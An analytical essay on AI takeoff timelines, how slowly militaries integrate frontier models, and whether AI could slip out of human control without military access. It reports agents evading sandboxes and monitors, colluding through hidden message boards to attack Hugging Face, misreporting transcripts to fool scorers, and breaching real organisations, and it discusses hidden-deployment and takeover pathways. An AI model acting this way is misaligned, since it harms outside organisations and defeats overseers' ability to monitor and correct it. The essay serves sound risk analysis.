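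They used several methods as checks on one another. The simplest, a straight-line extrapolation of recent improvement in research taste, gives a Superhuman AI Researcher in July or September 2027. Extending employees' reports of how much AI helps them gives mid-2028, and extending Anthropic's data on the share of work at each level of automation gives late 2027. Their full model, restricted to simulations that match a 1.7-fold speed-up in November, gives February 2027. Also requiring a 1.2-fold speed-up in May gives a later date, because help from AI then grew more slowly than in most of those simulations.

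Most of these methods have the same weakness: they rely heavily on data from one company over about a year. They also forecast a date rather than the length of takeoff. The group's forecast of a 35–65% chance that top-expert-dominating AI will arrive before 2028 is more informative about length. If both milestones fall in 2027, they must be only months apart, which is a fast takeoff by METR's measure.

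Mowshowitz is less convinced, and in *Quickly, There's No Time* he puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 below 50%, though not far below. He warns against treating superintelligence that year as the baseline. He would be surprised, but not shocked, if nothing close to a Superhuman AI Researcher existed by the end of 2028. He also reports that Paul Christiano, whose 2018 essay is the standard case for a slow takeoff, now expects very rapid progress very soon and thinks AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months.

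Christiano's change of mind deserves some weight because he had given a fast takeoff only about a one-in-three chance. But it isn't independent of the other revisions, since he was responding to much of the same evidence.

### Observations that would separate fast from gradual takeoff

Measuring the speed-up in progress at regular intervals would be the most useful check, because a fast takeoff requires it to keep growing. Lifland and colleagues use speed-ups of 1.2 for May 2026 and 1.7 for November. The part above 1 grew 3.5-fold in six months, from 0.2 to 0.7. If it kept growing at that rate, progress would be almost ten times as fast as normal by November 2027. But if the May figure should have been 1.4, progress would be only about three times as fast. Nobody can measure these numbers to within 0.2, so two readings are not enough to tell which path Anthropic is on. Two more readings,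 taken six months apart, would probably be enough.

The supply of chips is a second thing to watch. If progress keeps accelerating while a company's research computing power grows at its usual rate, chips are not yet the limit. If employees report ever larger productivity gains but progress settles at two or three times its normal pace, chips probably are the limit. Chan and colleagues recommend that companies track how they divide their computing power, how researchers spend their time and what share of research spending goes to computing power rather than people. They also suggest randomised comparisons of people working with and without AI, which would show how far to trust employees' estimates of their productivity gains.

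Sarma and colleagues suggest that people who expect slow progress should revise their assumptions if AI can complete software projects lasting several weeks on its own, or if it substantially automates more than half of AI research. Anthropic's 26% is about halfway to the second threshold, using Anthropic's definition of "leads". Naam's measure, the length of real research tasks that AI completes, is a good complement. If that length starts growing as quickly as benchmark trends predict, his main objection to the fast forecasts fails.

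Companies could also compare results. If OpenAI and Google show the same acceleration as Anthropic once their unreleased models are included, a flaw in Anthropic's scores is unlikely to explain it. McCandlish has promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis of its pace, which may help. But the company would choose what to redact from that report too, and competitors would most like to see the evidence about how the speed-up works.

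## How long militaries take to integrate new models

If takeoff lasts only nine to eighteen months, even a half-year delay in fielding a model matters. Most of the evidence with specific dates comes from the United States, where delays have varied widely by task. The National Security Agency, part of the Department of Defense, was reportedly using one restricted model within two weeks of its announcement. Military staff waited almost seven months for a version of ChatGPT they could use for unclassified work. The Navy took seven years to clear an unmanned helicopter for operations.

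### Where the time goes

A new model first spends time inside the laboratory that built it. Mythos Preview spent at least six weeks there, the time between Anthropic's first use of the model and its announcement.

The military then needs a contract, which can stall if the two sides disagree about what the military may do with the model. When the Pentagon opened its chatbot portal, GenAI.mil, in December 2025, officials said that Claude, ChatGPT and xAI's Grok would soon join Google's Gemini there. Anthropic then insisted on terms that ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous weapons, according to Vincent's *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (2026). The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Claude was still not on the portal almost nine months after it opened.

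Security accreditation comes next. It ends when an official signs an "authority to operate", a formal decision that a system is secure enough for a particular network. Models bound for GenAI.mil go through tests involving the Defense Information Systems Agency and the NSA, according to Military Times' *The military's ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon's GenAI platform* (2026). Another security concern is what a model can infer from data it is allowed to read. In MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*, Garrett Lee of the technology company Broadcom imagines a model combining properly protected records on maintenance, supplies and deployments into a forecast of which units will struggle over the next 60 days, a secret that no single document contained.

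An accredited model is of limited use until engineers connect it to military data and software. A Defense Department memo of May 2021 required the armed services to keep catalogues listing their data and how to access it. In January 2026, the Defense Secretary was still ordering them to hand over the catalogues, with a deadline of 30 days. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study, quotes an Army project manager who said in 2024 that the data his programme needed was scattered "all over the place" and unlabelled.

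Finally, people have to learn to use the model, and commanders have to adapt their procedures to it. The Army trains operators of its larger drones for at least a year. During the fighting with Yemen's Houthi forces in 2024, a warship captain put off installing an available AI-based software update because of uncertainty about using it in combat.

These steps can overlap. Officers can learn on last year's model while testers examine this year's, and a replacement for an approved model may need few new connections. Adding up the time for each step therefore overstates the lag for a force that already uses AI.

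### The 30-day target

On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed an AI strategy for the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense. He wrote that the department could not work with models that were months or years old. He told its digital and AI office to arrange with suppliers for the newest models to reach the forces within 30 days of public release, and made this a primary criterion for buying models.

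The 30 days start at public release, so they exclude the time a model spends inside the laboratory. If a company uses a model internally for six weeks before releasing it, the military gets the model about ten weeks after the company starts using it, even if the Pentagon meets the target exactly. No deadline applies to a model that a company keeps for its own research.

Hegseth also ordered a monthly "Barrier Removal Board", which can waive any requirement not set by statute, to clear away obstacles to data sharing, accreditation, testing, contracting and hiring. According to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, he now treats such obstacles as operational risks. But federal law requires field tests of weapons under realistic combat conditions, so the board can't waive them. It can probably speed up the adoption of chatbots much more than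 the adoption of weapons.

Hegseth's memo states that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", but it does not define alignment. He may have meant it in the AI researchers' sense, in which case he accepted the risk that matters most in a takeoff. But officials also use the word for agreement between offices, and the sentence comes in a passage about measuring speed, so he may only have meant that the department should not wait for everyone to agree. Either way, the public text does not tell officials to slow down if they have doubts about a model's goals. Even Davidson, who wants much faster procurement during an intelligence explosion, also wants it to be safe.

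One of the strategy's seven flagship projects is to build AI agents for battle management, from planning campaigns to carrying out the "kill chain", the steps between finding a target and striking it. Hegseth wanted first demonstrations of all seven projects within six months. He also told programme managers to insist on modular designs, so that an outside company can replace one component without the original contractor's help. A military that did both would have AI agents involved in planning and carrying out strikes, and could easily replace the model they run on with a newer one.

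### ChatGPT's seven months

ChatGPT's deployment on GenAI.mil is the test of these ambitions with the clearest dates. OpenAI announced the plan on February 9, 2026 (OpenAI, *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil*, 2026). In June, an OpenAI manager expected to announce the launch in early July (Edwards, *OpenAI to Launch ChatGPT on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in July*, 2026). ChatGPT went live on August 31, after what Tucker (*The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*, 2026) describes as months of security testing. That was 203 days after the announcement, nearly seven times the 30-day target.

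The comparison is a little unfair, because the Pentagon was approving a new supplier's product for the first time, while the target applies to each new model. OpenAI has now been through that first approval, so the next test is how soon its later models appear on the portal. If they appear within a month, Hegseth will have met his target for staff access.

Announcements can also make access look faster than it is. MeriTalk's *DOD Adds ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) listed Grok as already on the portal in February, but Vincent dates its arrival to August 31.

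Once a model is on the portal, people try it quickly. GenAI.mil had a million users within two months and more than 1.7 million by the end of August, out of a workforce of over 3 million. The Navy told its commands to move to the platform by April 30. These figures count unique users, so someone who logged in once counts the same as someone who uses it all day. The Army's XVIII Airborne Corps offers better evidence of routine use. According to the Pentagon, nine writers there used the platform to produce a complete operations order for an exercise in six weeks, which would traditionally take a much larger staff six to nine months.

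Military users who get access to a model don't automatically get all its abilities. One official told Vincent in September that 20 minutes with Claude at home got as much done as four hours on government systems. The official could not connect GenAI.mil to an inbox or build agents with it. But in July a Pentagon task force had been teaching sailors in Hawaii to build AI agents, so what a user could do in 2026 depended a good deal on where they worked. Pentagon and OpenAI officials also don't intend the models on GenAI.mil for combat uses, which the department handles separately on classified networks.

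### Replacing Claude on classified networks

Maven, a targeting system supplied by the data company Palantir, has been in development since 2017. For most of that time, it relied on computer vision, which recognises objects in images. Steckler cites an intelligence official who said that computer vision raised the number of targets staff could process each day from under 100 to 1,000, and that Claude raised it to 5,000. A frontier model was therefore already part of a targeting system when the United States went to war with Iran in 2026.

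Around the end of February, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" and ordered staff to remove its products from national security systems. On September 10, Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said that about 90% of classified work had moved to other suppliers and that Maven had moved "months ago" (Vincent, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, 2026). If "months" means at least two, Maven changed models less than five months after the order.

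Michael is not a neutral source, because the department is fighting Anthropic in court. In late August, a federal judge called the designation illegal, while a second case was still open. Still, the switch is the best available evidence that a new model can use the connections built for an old one. Palantir and the Pentagon spent years building the software around Maven, then changed the model inside it within months. They were under unusual political pressure to hurry, so another change of supplier might take longer, though an upgrade from the same supplier could well be faster.

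OpenAI announced its own agreement for classified networks in March. Under principles it published on July 8, its contracts don't allow its technology to be used for mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons or high-stakes automated decisions, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Hegseth had set the same day as the deadline for putting "any lawful use" language into the department's AI contracts. If a contract contains both that language and OpenAI's limits, officials and OpenAI will have to settle which one prevails. A ban on directing autonomous weapons could keep a model from gaining authority over forces, however quickly it passed its tests.

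Accreditation on classified networks is also far from routine. In January, Hegseth called for rapid mutual recognition of approvals. In October, more than nine months later, his under secretary, Michael, asked an advisory board to study how commercial AI companies get authorisation, network access and customer data on those networks, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Orders Review of Commercial AI, Cloud on Classified Networks*. He also asked whether a common approval, valid across several parts of the military, was feasible.

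### Why weapons and command change more slowly

Steckler, a former Army aviation officer, sorts the barriers to military AI into eight kinds: technical problems, culture, bureaucracy, politics, industrial capacity, testing, integration into units and human oversight. He uses autonomous drones as his example because they face all eight.

The US Army's attempt to pair helicopters with drones shows how long a force can own a technology without using it well. In Iraq from 2006, a brigade paired Apache attack helicopters with drones, and its commander said that mission success rose from 80% to as much as 95%. From 2014 the Army tried to repeat this with the Shadow, an ageing surveillance drone that took a long time to launch and could not fly in weather that Apaches could handle. Some units left their Shadows behind when they deployed, so counting the drones in units would have overstated the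 Army's progress. The Army kept the scheme going until 2025, and named one squadron its top aviation battalion partly for its commitment to the scheme.

Buying has been slow too. In 2023, the Pentagon's Replicator programme promised thousands of cheap autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months, but it had delivered only hundreds by its deadline. The Navy ordered its MQ-8C Fire Scout helicopter in 2012 and flew it within a year, but spent six more years on development and safety assessments before clearing it in 2019. In 2024, the Navy decided to get rid of the aircraft. Some purchases have been faster. SpektreWorks, a company with perhaps fifteen employees, won a contract in summer 2025 for LUCAS, an attack drone copied from an Iranian design. The drone was flying in combat less than a year later.

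Michael Horowitz, a political scientist and former Pentagon official, argues in his "adoption-capacity theory" that the speed of adoption depends on money and on how much an organisation has to change to use a technology at scale. A chatbot account is cheap and leaves everyone's job roughly as it was. A drone swarm with authority to attack might also be affordable, but it would require new doctrine and training, and a smaller role for the officers who have to approve it. The theory therefore predicts that the lag will grow with each level of integration, even if all four levels use the same model.

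Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026), in *AI and International Security*, interviewed national security leaders for OpenAI, many of whom named adoption as the decisive factor. Richard Danzig, the former Navy secretary, compared a military that can't absorb AI to a person who sits before a feast but whose "jaw is wired shut". The paper also shows how badly a long-lived weapon could fare. If AI makes undersea sensing advance ten times as fast from 2030, then before the last boat in a new class of missile submarines first deploys, the science will be fifty years past the level expected at the end of the submarine's life.

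Drones are harder to build and test than software that advises people, so Steckler's examples probably overstate the lag for planning tools. But faster software doesn't necessarily speed up the rest of a campaign. The United States struck over 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of the Iran war, or about 340 a day, while Maven's users could reportedly process 5,000 a day. Something else, perhaps aircraft, munitions or human approval, must have limited the number of strikes.

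Cutting safeguards won't always shorten the lag either. In May 2025, the Pentagon ordered cuts of nearly 74% to the staff of its testing office and 80% to the office's budget. With fewer testers, systems will wait longer to be tested. Officials could skip the tests to field systems sooner, but troops may then refuse to trust those systems.

### What war speeds up

Steckler expects a total war with a rival such as China to remove political obstacles first and bureaucratic ones soon after. Military culture would change next, once the harm done by old habits became obvious. Factories and supply chains would take longest, because no order can produce a missing component. Past wars suggest he is right that war would only partly remove these obstacles. The American military took years to deliver enough mine-resistant vehicles in Iraq and Afghanistan, despite urgent requests. The United States agreed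 to send F-16 fighters to Ukraine in May 2023, but the first arrived in August 2024, and Ukrainian pilots needed several more months to fly them consistently.

Ukraine has gone furthest in shortening approvals, which took one to two years for unmanned systems before 2022 and now take as little as two weeks. Soldiers can tolerate the risk because the drones are cheap and a person usually flies them. One told Steckler that if a system goes wrong, "we simply stop using it". Ukraine still trained over 50,000 drone pilots in 2025, so quick approval has not yet given machines much authority. China lacks Ukraine's wartime experience, but its companies make over 80% of the world's commercial drones, so it could turn an approved design into a large force much more easily. Steckler also thinks China has invested in the ways of spreading technology that the United States struggles with. This evidence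 doesn't include a date when a Chinese unit began using a particular model, so any figure for China's lag would be a guess.

### Agencies that get a model early

A government can shorten the lag most by getting a model before the public does. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview to about 40 organisations because it considered the model's hacking abilities too dangerous for a wide release (The Decoder, *The NSA is using Anthropic's most powerful AI model Mythos*). On April 19, 12 days after Anthropic announced the model, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) cited two sources saying that the NSA was using it even though the Pentagon was trying to cut the company off. Reuters could not immediately verify the report (*US security agency is using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist, Axios reports*, 2026). If the sources are right, the NSA had the model within eight weeks of Anthropic's first internal use. Britain's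 intelligence services also had access through the AI Security Institute, according to Axios.

By June, the NSA was reportedly using Mythos for offensive hacking, with about six Anthropic engineers working inside the agency (Ferreira, 2026, *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims*). The engineers could explain the model to its users and connect it to their tools, which would shorten the time both steps take.

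Such access can end abruptly. The NSA lost access to Mythos 5 in June after new export restrictions, according to *US spy agency loses access to key AI tool*, a California Telegraph repost of a summary by the Russian state broadcaster RT of a New York Times report. This account is third-hand, but it fits with Moon (2026), *Anthropic gets US government's permission to redeploy its Mythos cybersecurity AI model*, which reported on June 27 that Anthropic was restoring the model to selected organisations with the government's permission. It is unclear whether the NSA was among them.

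Early access may become more routine. A June executive order on AI and cybersecurity provides for voluntary NSA testing of models. Testing a model is not the same as using it, but an agency that tests one before release learns what it can do and could ask for more access.

People may also connect new models to military systems without waiting for approval. In October, *WIRED* alleged that an Accenture contractor had connected a personal AI coding agent to a Pentagon system that several intelligence agencies use. The agent reportedly ran there for about two months and appears to have sent passwords and a network map to an outside website. Accenture says that an independent investigation found the allegations to be without merit, according to IBTimes UK's *Accenture Contractor Allegedly Linked Personal Claude AI Agent to Pentagon System* (2026). If the allegations are true, a current model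 reached an unclassified military network without any of the usual steps.

### When AI does the integration work

AI systems could also shorten the lag by doing some of the integration work. A Pentagon task force that builds AI tools inside military units worked with the 101st Airborne Division to make an agent that cut a cyber task from 100 hours to 15. In under three months, the Army built a chatbot that answers recruiters' policy questions. On October 7, the Pentagon announced a pilot in which AI will help manage classified and other sensitive information (Lawrence 2026, *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information*). If the pilot works, it could speed up decisions about which data a new model may be given.

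Savings like these are largest for paperwork and coding. Suppose that an 18-month lag consists of 6 months of such work and 12 months of exercises, approvals and changes to procedure. An 85% cut, like the one at Fort Campbell, would reduce the paperwork and coding to under a month and the whole lag to about 13 months. To shorten it much further, the military would have to let AI approve things that officers now approve themselves. Commanders in a race might accept that, but they would be handing over some of the oversight that the delay had protected.

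### The lag at each level

The estimates below assume peacetime and count from a new American model's first use inside the laboratory. The estimate for routine staff use adds two months to the one for access, because GenAI.mil reached a million users two months after it opened. The estimate for replacing a targeting model adds six weeks of internal use to Maven's switch, which took under five months.

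| Level | Observed cases | Estimated lag | How far to trust it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Mythos Preview at the NSA, about 8 weeks; ChatGPT on GenAI.mil, almost 7 months from announcement to launch | 2 to 7 months | The short figure is weak because it rests on unnamed sources. The long one has firm dates but leaves out any time before the announcement. |
| Routine staff use | A million users on GenAI.mil within 2 months of its opening | 4 to 9 months | Weak, because the count includes people who may have logged in only once |
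| A place in planning or targeting systems | Claude's replacement in Maven, under 5 months | About 6 months for a replacement; perhaps a year or more for a first connection | Weak. The first figure depends on one official's loosely dated remark, and the second is a guess. |
| Authority over forces | No documented case for a frontier model; Fire Scout, 7 years from contract to clearance; LUCAS, under a year from contract to combat | 1 to 7 years | Very weak, because both cases are aircraft with older or simpler software |

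## What AI systems can do without access to military systems

Slow military adoption doesn't limit what an AI system can reach on its own over the internet. In 2026, AI agents (models that act on a computer over many steps) broke into the systems of companies uninvolved in the tests the agents were taking. This supports the view that humans could lose control of an AI system inside a laboratory before any army fields it. It is less clear whether that loss could be permanent, because breaking into a company's servers is easier than keeping control of them once people try to take them back.

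### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, during a test of the agents' hacking ability. OpenAI gave its own account in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt of the research group Redwood Research give an independent account in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

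The test, ExploitGym, gives each agent a program with a particular weakness and asks it to use that weakness to retrieve a hidden code. On July 8, OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on the test, with fewer safeguards than its public products have. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone and without the internet. The test has 898 tasks, including 198 that none of OpenAI's models had ever solved, and some of the tasks were impossible. Agents stuck on them looked for ways to cheat and found a way to leave messages for one another. By July 13, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

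Within hours, the agents worked out how to produce the hidden codes. They expected the automatic scorer to check how they had obtained the codes, so they spent days looking for ways to fool it. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly to find out how the scorer worked. OpenAI's scorer did not check how they had obtained the codes, so the attack could not have improved their scores. Of the 533 agents active on the message board during the attack, over 90% joined in, and a few refused. Those who joined recognised that the attack went beyond their task, but helping the other agents mattered more in their reasoning.

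The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of one and obtained a limited amount of private data. According to 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI*, the attack required an emergency response but caused no major damage. 80,000 Hours is a careers organisation that considers losing control to AI the world's most pressing problem, so it has little reason to play down the harm.

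The attack faded before OpenAI knew about it. Most of the agents stopped at once early on July 12, for reasons nobody has established, and Hugging Face locked out the rest on July 13. OpenAI's alarm went off on July 19 because agents had gained administrator access to one of its research clusters. OpenAI began stopping the tests that day and connected the activity to Hugging Face on July 20.

OpenAI could have found out about the agents' activity much earlier. An agent left the first message for other agents on May 12, 68 days before the alarm, and an internal team noticed some of this activity in late May. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI's technical report shows that the company missed and failed to act on several warnings. In early July, the agents' heavy use brought down an internal service. OpenAI rebuilt the service and wiped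 the message board without understanding the board's significance, and by July 8 the agents had a new board.

OpenAI also monitors its models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but it did not use these monitors on these tests. It estimates that its system as of late August would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in, though the July version might have done worse.

The independent account also has limits. The three investigators had six days at OpenAI and concentrated on July 7 to 13, so their account leaves out the later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI could remove non-public information, though the investigators say it removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond what they noted. In about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, the agent had made small changes that misreported what it had done. The agents did this to fool the scorer, but human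 investigators rely on the same transcripts.

### Anthropic's breaches and later cases

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic reported on July 30, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), that Claude models had broken into three real organisations during six of those runs. The earliest incidents were in April. The models had been told they had no internet access, but Anthropic and Irregular, the outside company that supplied the test environments, had left a connection open by mistake. The models therefore took the real systems for part of the exercise, at least at first.

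In the most serious case, Claude Opus 4.7 obtained passwords and other credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of an organisation's live data. In another, malware that Mythos 5 had put online ran on 15 real computers. Anthropic reached two of the three organisations, and neither had detected the activity.

The models reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. Opus 4.7 carried on in all four runs. Mythos 5 reasoned that its plan would be wrong on the real internet, then convinced itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers showed the year as 2026. An unreleased research model stopped when it concluded that its target was real, though later than Anthropic would have liked. Anthropic sees a possible improvement from older models to newer ones but cautions that three incidents are not a controlled comparison. It attributes the breaches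 mainly to operational mistakes. Outsiders had not yet checked that judgement, as Anthropic was still discussing an independent review with METR.

More cases have become public since. The first three in the table come from 80,000 Hours, which also lists an Australian government healthcare site among the agents' targets. The WorkOS case is from Bot Mutiny's *WorkOS Says AI Agent Escaped Researcher's Sandbox and Pulled Customer Records* (2026), and the last is from Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*.

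| Case | Setting | Harm | Discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| A German programming wiki, May and June | OpenAI agents used it to share answers to their tasks | About 17,000 edits | Independent researchers published the evidence on September 4 |
| RubyGems, a software service, about two months before Hugging Face | OpenAI agents | OpenAI says the agents carried out only "benign tasks" | OpenAI confirmed the attack on September 11 |
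| Britain's AI Security Institute | The institute's own hacking tests | 19 unauthorised actions against real targets, in 10 of 122 runs | The institute reported it on August 4 |
| WorkOS, a company that sells tools to software developers, October | A researcher was testing a hacking agent | The agent copied customer records | WorkOS noticed unusual traffic on October 30 and closed the opening |
| An OpenAI agent, autumn | The agent had just had its working memory reset | None: it wrote scripts to copy outgoing email secretly but never ran them | OpenAI disclosed it on November 18 |

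The explanation of the WorkOS case depends on the account of the researcher, who came forward and said the agent had escaped from its test environment. If that is right, escapes are no longer confined to AI companies and government institutes. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies.

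### Whether humans lost control

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told a conference in November that "we are already seeing significant loss of control events". He pointed out that the agents had taken over a large part of OpenAI's own computing infrastructure. A United Nations scientific panel describes loss of control as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. OpenAI's situation arguably met that description in early July, when it rebuilt a service and the agents soon began misusing it again.

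OpenAI had not lost control under the stricter definition, which requires that humans can no longer correct, stop or replace a system. It had failed to use its control because the people who could have stopped the agents didn't know what the agents were doing. It began shutting down the runs on the day of the alarm. This could not undo the copying of data, but none of the known incidents left behind an AI system that people were unable to stop.

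The record therefore shows that unauthorised action can start in a laboratory test and reach outside systems without military involvement, but not that the consequences would be permanent. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, warn against moving too quickly from the first claim to the second. They separate an AI-caused catastrophe into stages, each of which needs its own evidence: a dangerous process has real-world effects, the effects spread widely, attempts to intervene fail, civilisation suffers a disaster, and preservation or recovery fails. The attack on Hugging Face had real effects, but it ended without spreading across society.

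Known incidents are also a poor sample of all incidents. The wiki edits stayed out of the news for about three months even though the wiki was public, and the disputed leak involving an Accenture contractor's agent became public only through *WIRED*. An armed force could classify a similar failure and keep it secret for decades. A shortage of public reports about military AI failures is therefore weak evidence that military AI has gone well.

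### How an AI might take over without an army

In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra (2026), one of the three investigators, gives her personal view that the July attack feels "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover", compared with the cheating that researchers had documented six months earlier. In the earlier cases, single agents had altered tests or looked up answers they weren't supposed to see. In the July attack, over a thousand agents cooperated for days on a common plan, and some gave up their own chance of success to help the others.

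She expects a takeover to go through the AI company first. She thinks that within about six months, agents will probably be able to maintain a hidden deployment, meaning copies that keep running inside the company without permission. They could then weaken the systems meant to detect them and bring newer, more capable models over to their side. Meanwhile, the company would hand more of its work to AI and keep supplying the chips. Eventually the agents could control the company and the design of its future models.

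Armed forces enter Cotra's account only at the end, when governments and militaries may depend on the same systems and the agents could use that dependence to seize "hard power". A commenter on her post listed seven ways an AI might finish a takeover, including a robot coup and threats to use nuclear or biological weapons, and thought most would not be available within six months. However, Cotra's six-month estimate is for the hidden deployment, not the takeover.

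Others think that an AI would never need an army. It could hack into computers and use them to run more copies of itself. It could steal or earn money and pay people who never learn who employs them. It could also persuade officials to leave it alone, and threaten people with a disease or use one. The AI Sable takes this route in Yudkowsky and Soares's story, where conventional forces would have no target to attack.

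The 2026 incidents provide evidence for only part of this. They show that agents can hack into real organisations. The evidence that agents can get money is weak, since Mythos 5 needed a small sum during one run and failed in several attempts to get it. There is hardly any evidence that they can persuade people. In one exchange that OpenAI published, an agent suggested emailing the owner of a dataset to ask for access, and another agent rejected the idea. None of the incidents involved biology. But the agents were trying to pass tests, so the fact that they didn't attempt something is little evidence that they couldn't have done it.

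The main objection is that AI systems depend on people to run the power stations and factories that supply their chips with electricity, cooling and replacement parts. As long as people can switch off the power, an AI that openly opposed them would risk its own existence. In *AI 2027*, Agent-5 holds back from an open coup for this reason. On this view, an AI could do great harm from inside a laboratory, but lasting control would require soldiers or robots, and an industrial base that could run without human consent.

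The objection is strongest for an AI that wants to survive. An AI that killed everybody before it could maintain its own power supply would eventually stop running, so a careful one would wait. A reckless or mistaken AI might kill everybody anyway, and humans would still have lost control permanently. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish three permanent outcomes: extinction, a collapse of civilisation that people cannot reverse, and disempowerment, in which people survive but never regain meaningful influence over their future. Anyone arguing that AI would cause extinction has to explain why people scattered across the world would all fail to survive or adapt. Disempowerment could happen without a disaster, but arguing for it requires explaining why people could no longer take back what they had handed over.

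### Six conditions for a fast catastrophe

*AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (Luuk, 2026) breaks the dispute into six conditions. Hendrik Luuk, a researcher at the drug company Pfizer, defines intelligence as skill at choosing which ideas to test, knowledge as what the system can already look up, and control as the actions it is able and allowed to take. The agent must have the right knowledge from the start or learn it quickly, and it must meet all the other conditions.

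| Condition | What a fast catastrophe requires | The Hugging Face attack |
|---|---|---|
| T1 | A superintelligent agent exists | Not met |
| T2 | The agent already has the knowledge it needs | Partly: the agents had to discover new flaws |
| T3 | If not, it acquires the knowledge quickly | Met for software, within days |
| T4 | It quickly turns knowledge into control over something that could cause a catastrophe | It got control of servers in three days, but of nothing catastrophic |
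| T5 | Knowledge and control together make it able to cause the catastrophe | Not reached |
| T6 | It soon uses that ability to catastrophic effect | Not reached |

Luuk doesn't put probabilities on the conditions. T5 follows from his definitions, so a reader has to judge whether the agent exists, whether it gets the knowledge in time, whether it gets control, and whether it misuses them. If each had a 50% chance given the ones before it, the chance of all four would be about 6%. At 80% each, it would be 41%. Someone who thinks superintelligence would make the other steps easy should give those steps high probabilities. Luuk acknowledges that a catastrophe could also happen more slowly or by accident.

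Luuk uses "fast" to mean minutes to a couple of weeks, which is much shorter than a fast takeoff as defined here. An AI that took four months to gain control would not be fast by his definition, but it would still finish before most armies had connected a new model to their planning systems. So showing that a two-week catastrophe is unlikely doesn't settle whether humans could lose control before military integration.

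Luuk describes three ways the conditions could be met. In the first, something capable of causing a catastrophe already exists and is protected only by weak authorisation controls. A nuclear arsenal would be an example if its safeguards were that weak, and connecting AI to weapons would weaken them further. In the second, everything the agent needs is digital, so it can learn and act at the speed of computers. In the third, the agent has to invent a new physical technology, and the experiments are likely to slow it down however intelligent it is.

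### What intelligence can speed up

Luuk supports the last claim with a simulation in which an agent searches for improvements by testing one hypothesis at a time. A given test takes every agent the same time, so intelligence affects only which hypothesis an agent tests next. With probability *b*, the agent picks the best useful hypothesis available, and otherwise it picks one at random. If a share *r* of the hypotheses are useful, its next pick is useful with probability *b* + (1 − *b*) × *r*.

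Luuk gives a superintelligent agent a *b* of 0.9 and a regular agent a *b* of 0.1. If half the hypotheses are useful, the superintelligent agent has a 95% chance of finding a useful one and the regular agent has a 55% chance, so the superintelligent agent is only 1.7 times as fast. If one hypothesis in a hundred is useful, the chances are about 90% and 11%, and the superintelligent agent is about eight times as fast. With these values of *b*, the ratio can't exceed nine (0.9 divided by 0.1).

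Intelligence helps most when the search is hard, but a hard search in the physical world also involves slow tests. Luuk calls this a dilemma for people who predict a fast takeoff. When he made each test take 100 times as long, to represent physical experiments, even a perfect chooser needed 902 units of time, compared with 9.4 in a digital setting. In drug research, for example, a chemist can think of a promising molecule in an afternoon, but the clinical trials take years.

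The limit of nine comes from the numbers Luuk chose. If a regular agent had a *b* of 0.01, the limit would be 90. The model also assumes that a cleverer agent can't design quicker experiments or learn more from each result, though those abilities are much of what people mean by research taste. Luuk describes the simulation as an illustration of his argument, not an empirical model of real AI systems.

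Luuk also tests what happens when some steps require outside approval. In the digital setting, approvals cut the superintelligent agent's advantage from 8.6 times to 2.8 times. For example, if one agent needs 10 days for a job and another needs 90, making both wait an extra 30 days reduces the advantage from nine times to three. Luuk therefore argues that limiting what AI systems are allowed to do protects people better than limiting their intelligence. He recommends approvals that require more than one person, or a physical key.

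But agents in the simulation can only wait for an approval, while real agents may find a way around it. OpenAI's restrictions were supposed to keep its agents apart from one another and off the internet, but the agents got past them using previously unknown flaws, despite OpenAI's earlier testing. Luuk accepts that if every complex system has such a flaw, and a superintelligent agent would always find it in time, restricting control is futile and only alignment can help. He doubts that this is true of every system. The July attack shows that it was true of one company's test environment, which is a much easier target than a missile launch system.

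### Breaking in and staying in

The two sides disagree most about T4. People who think an AI needs no army expect it to turn knowledge into decisive control by itself, through software, money and persuasion. Those who think it does need one expect that to happen only if people give it weapons, factories or authority. Luuk's conditions leave out part of this disagreement because he assumes that an agent that gains control keeps it long enough for the remaining steps. In the 2026 incidents, the agents soon lost what they had gained. Besides gaining control, an AI would have to keep it against people who know about the AI and want to remove it.

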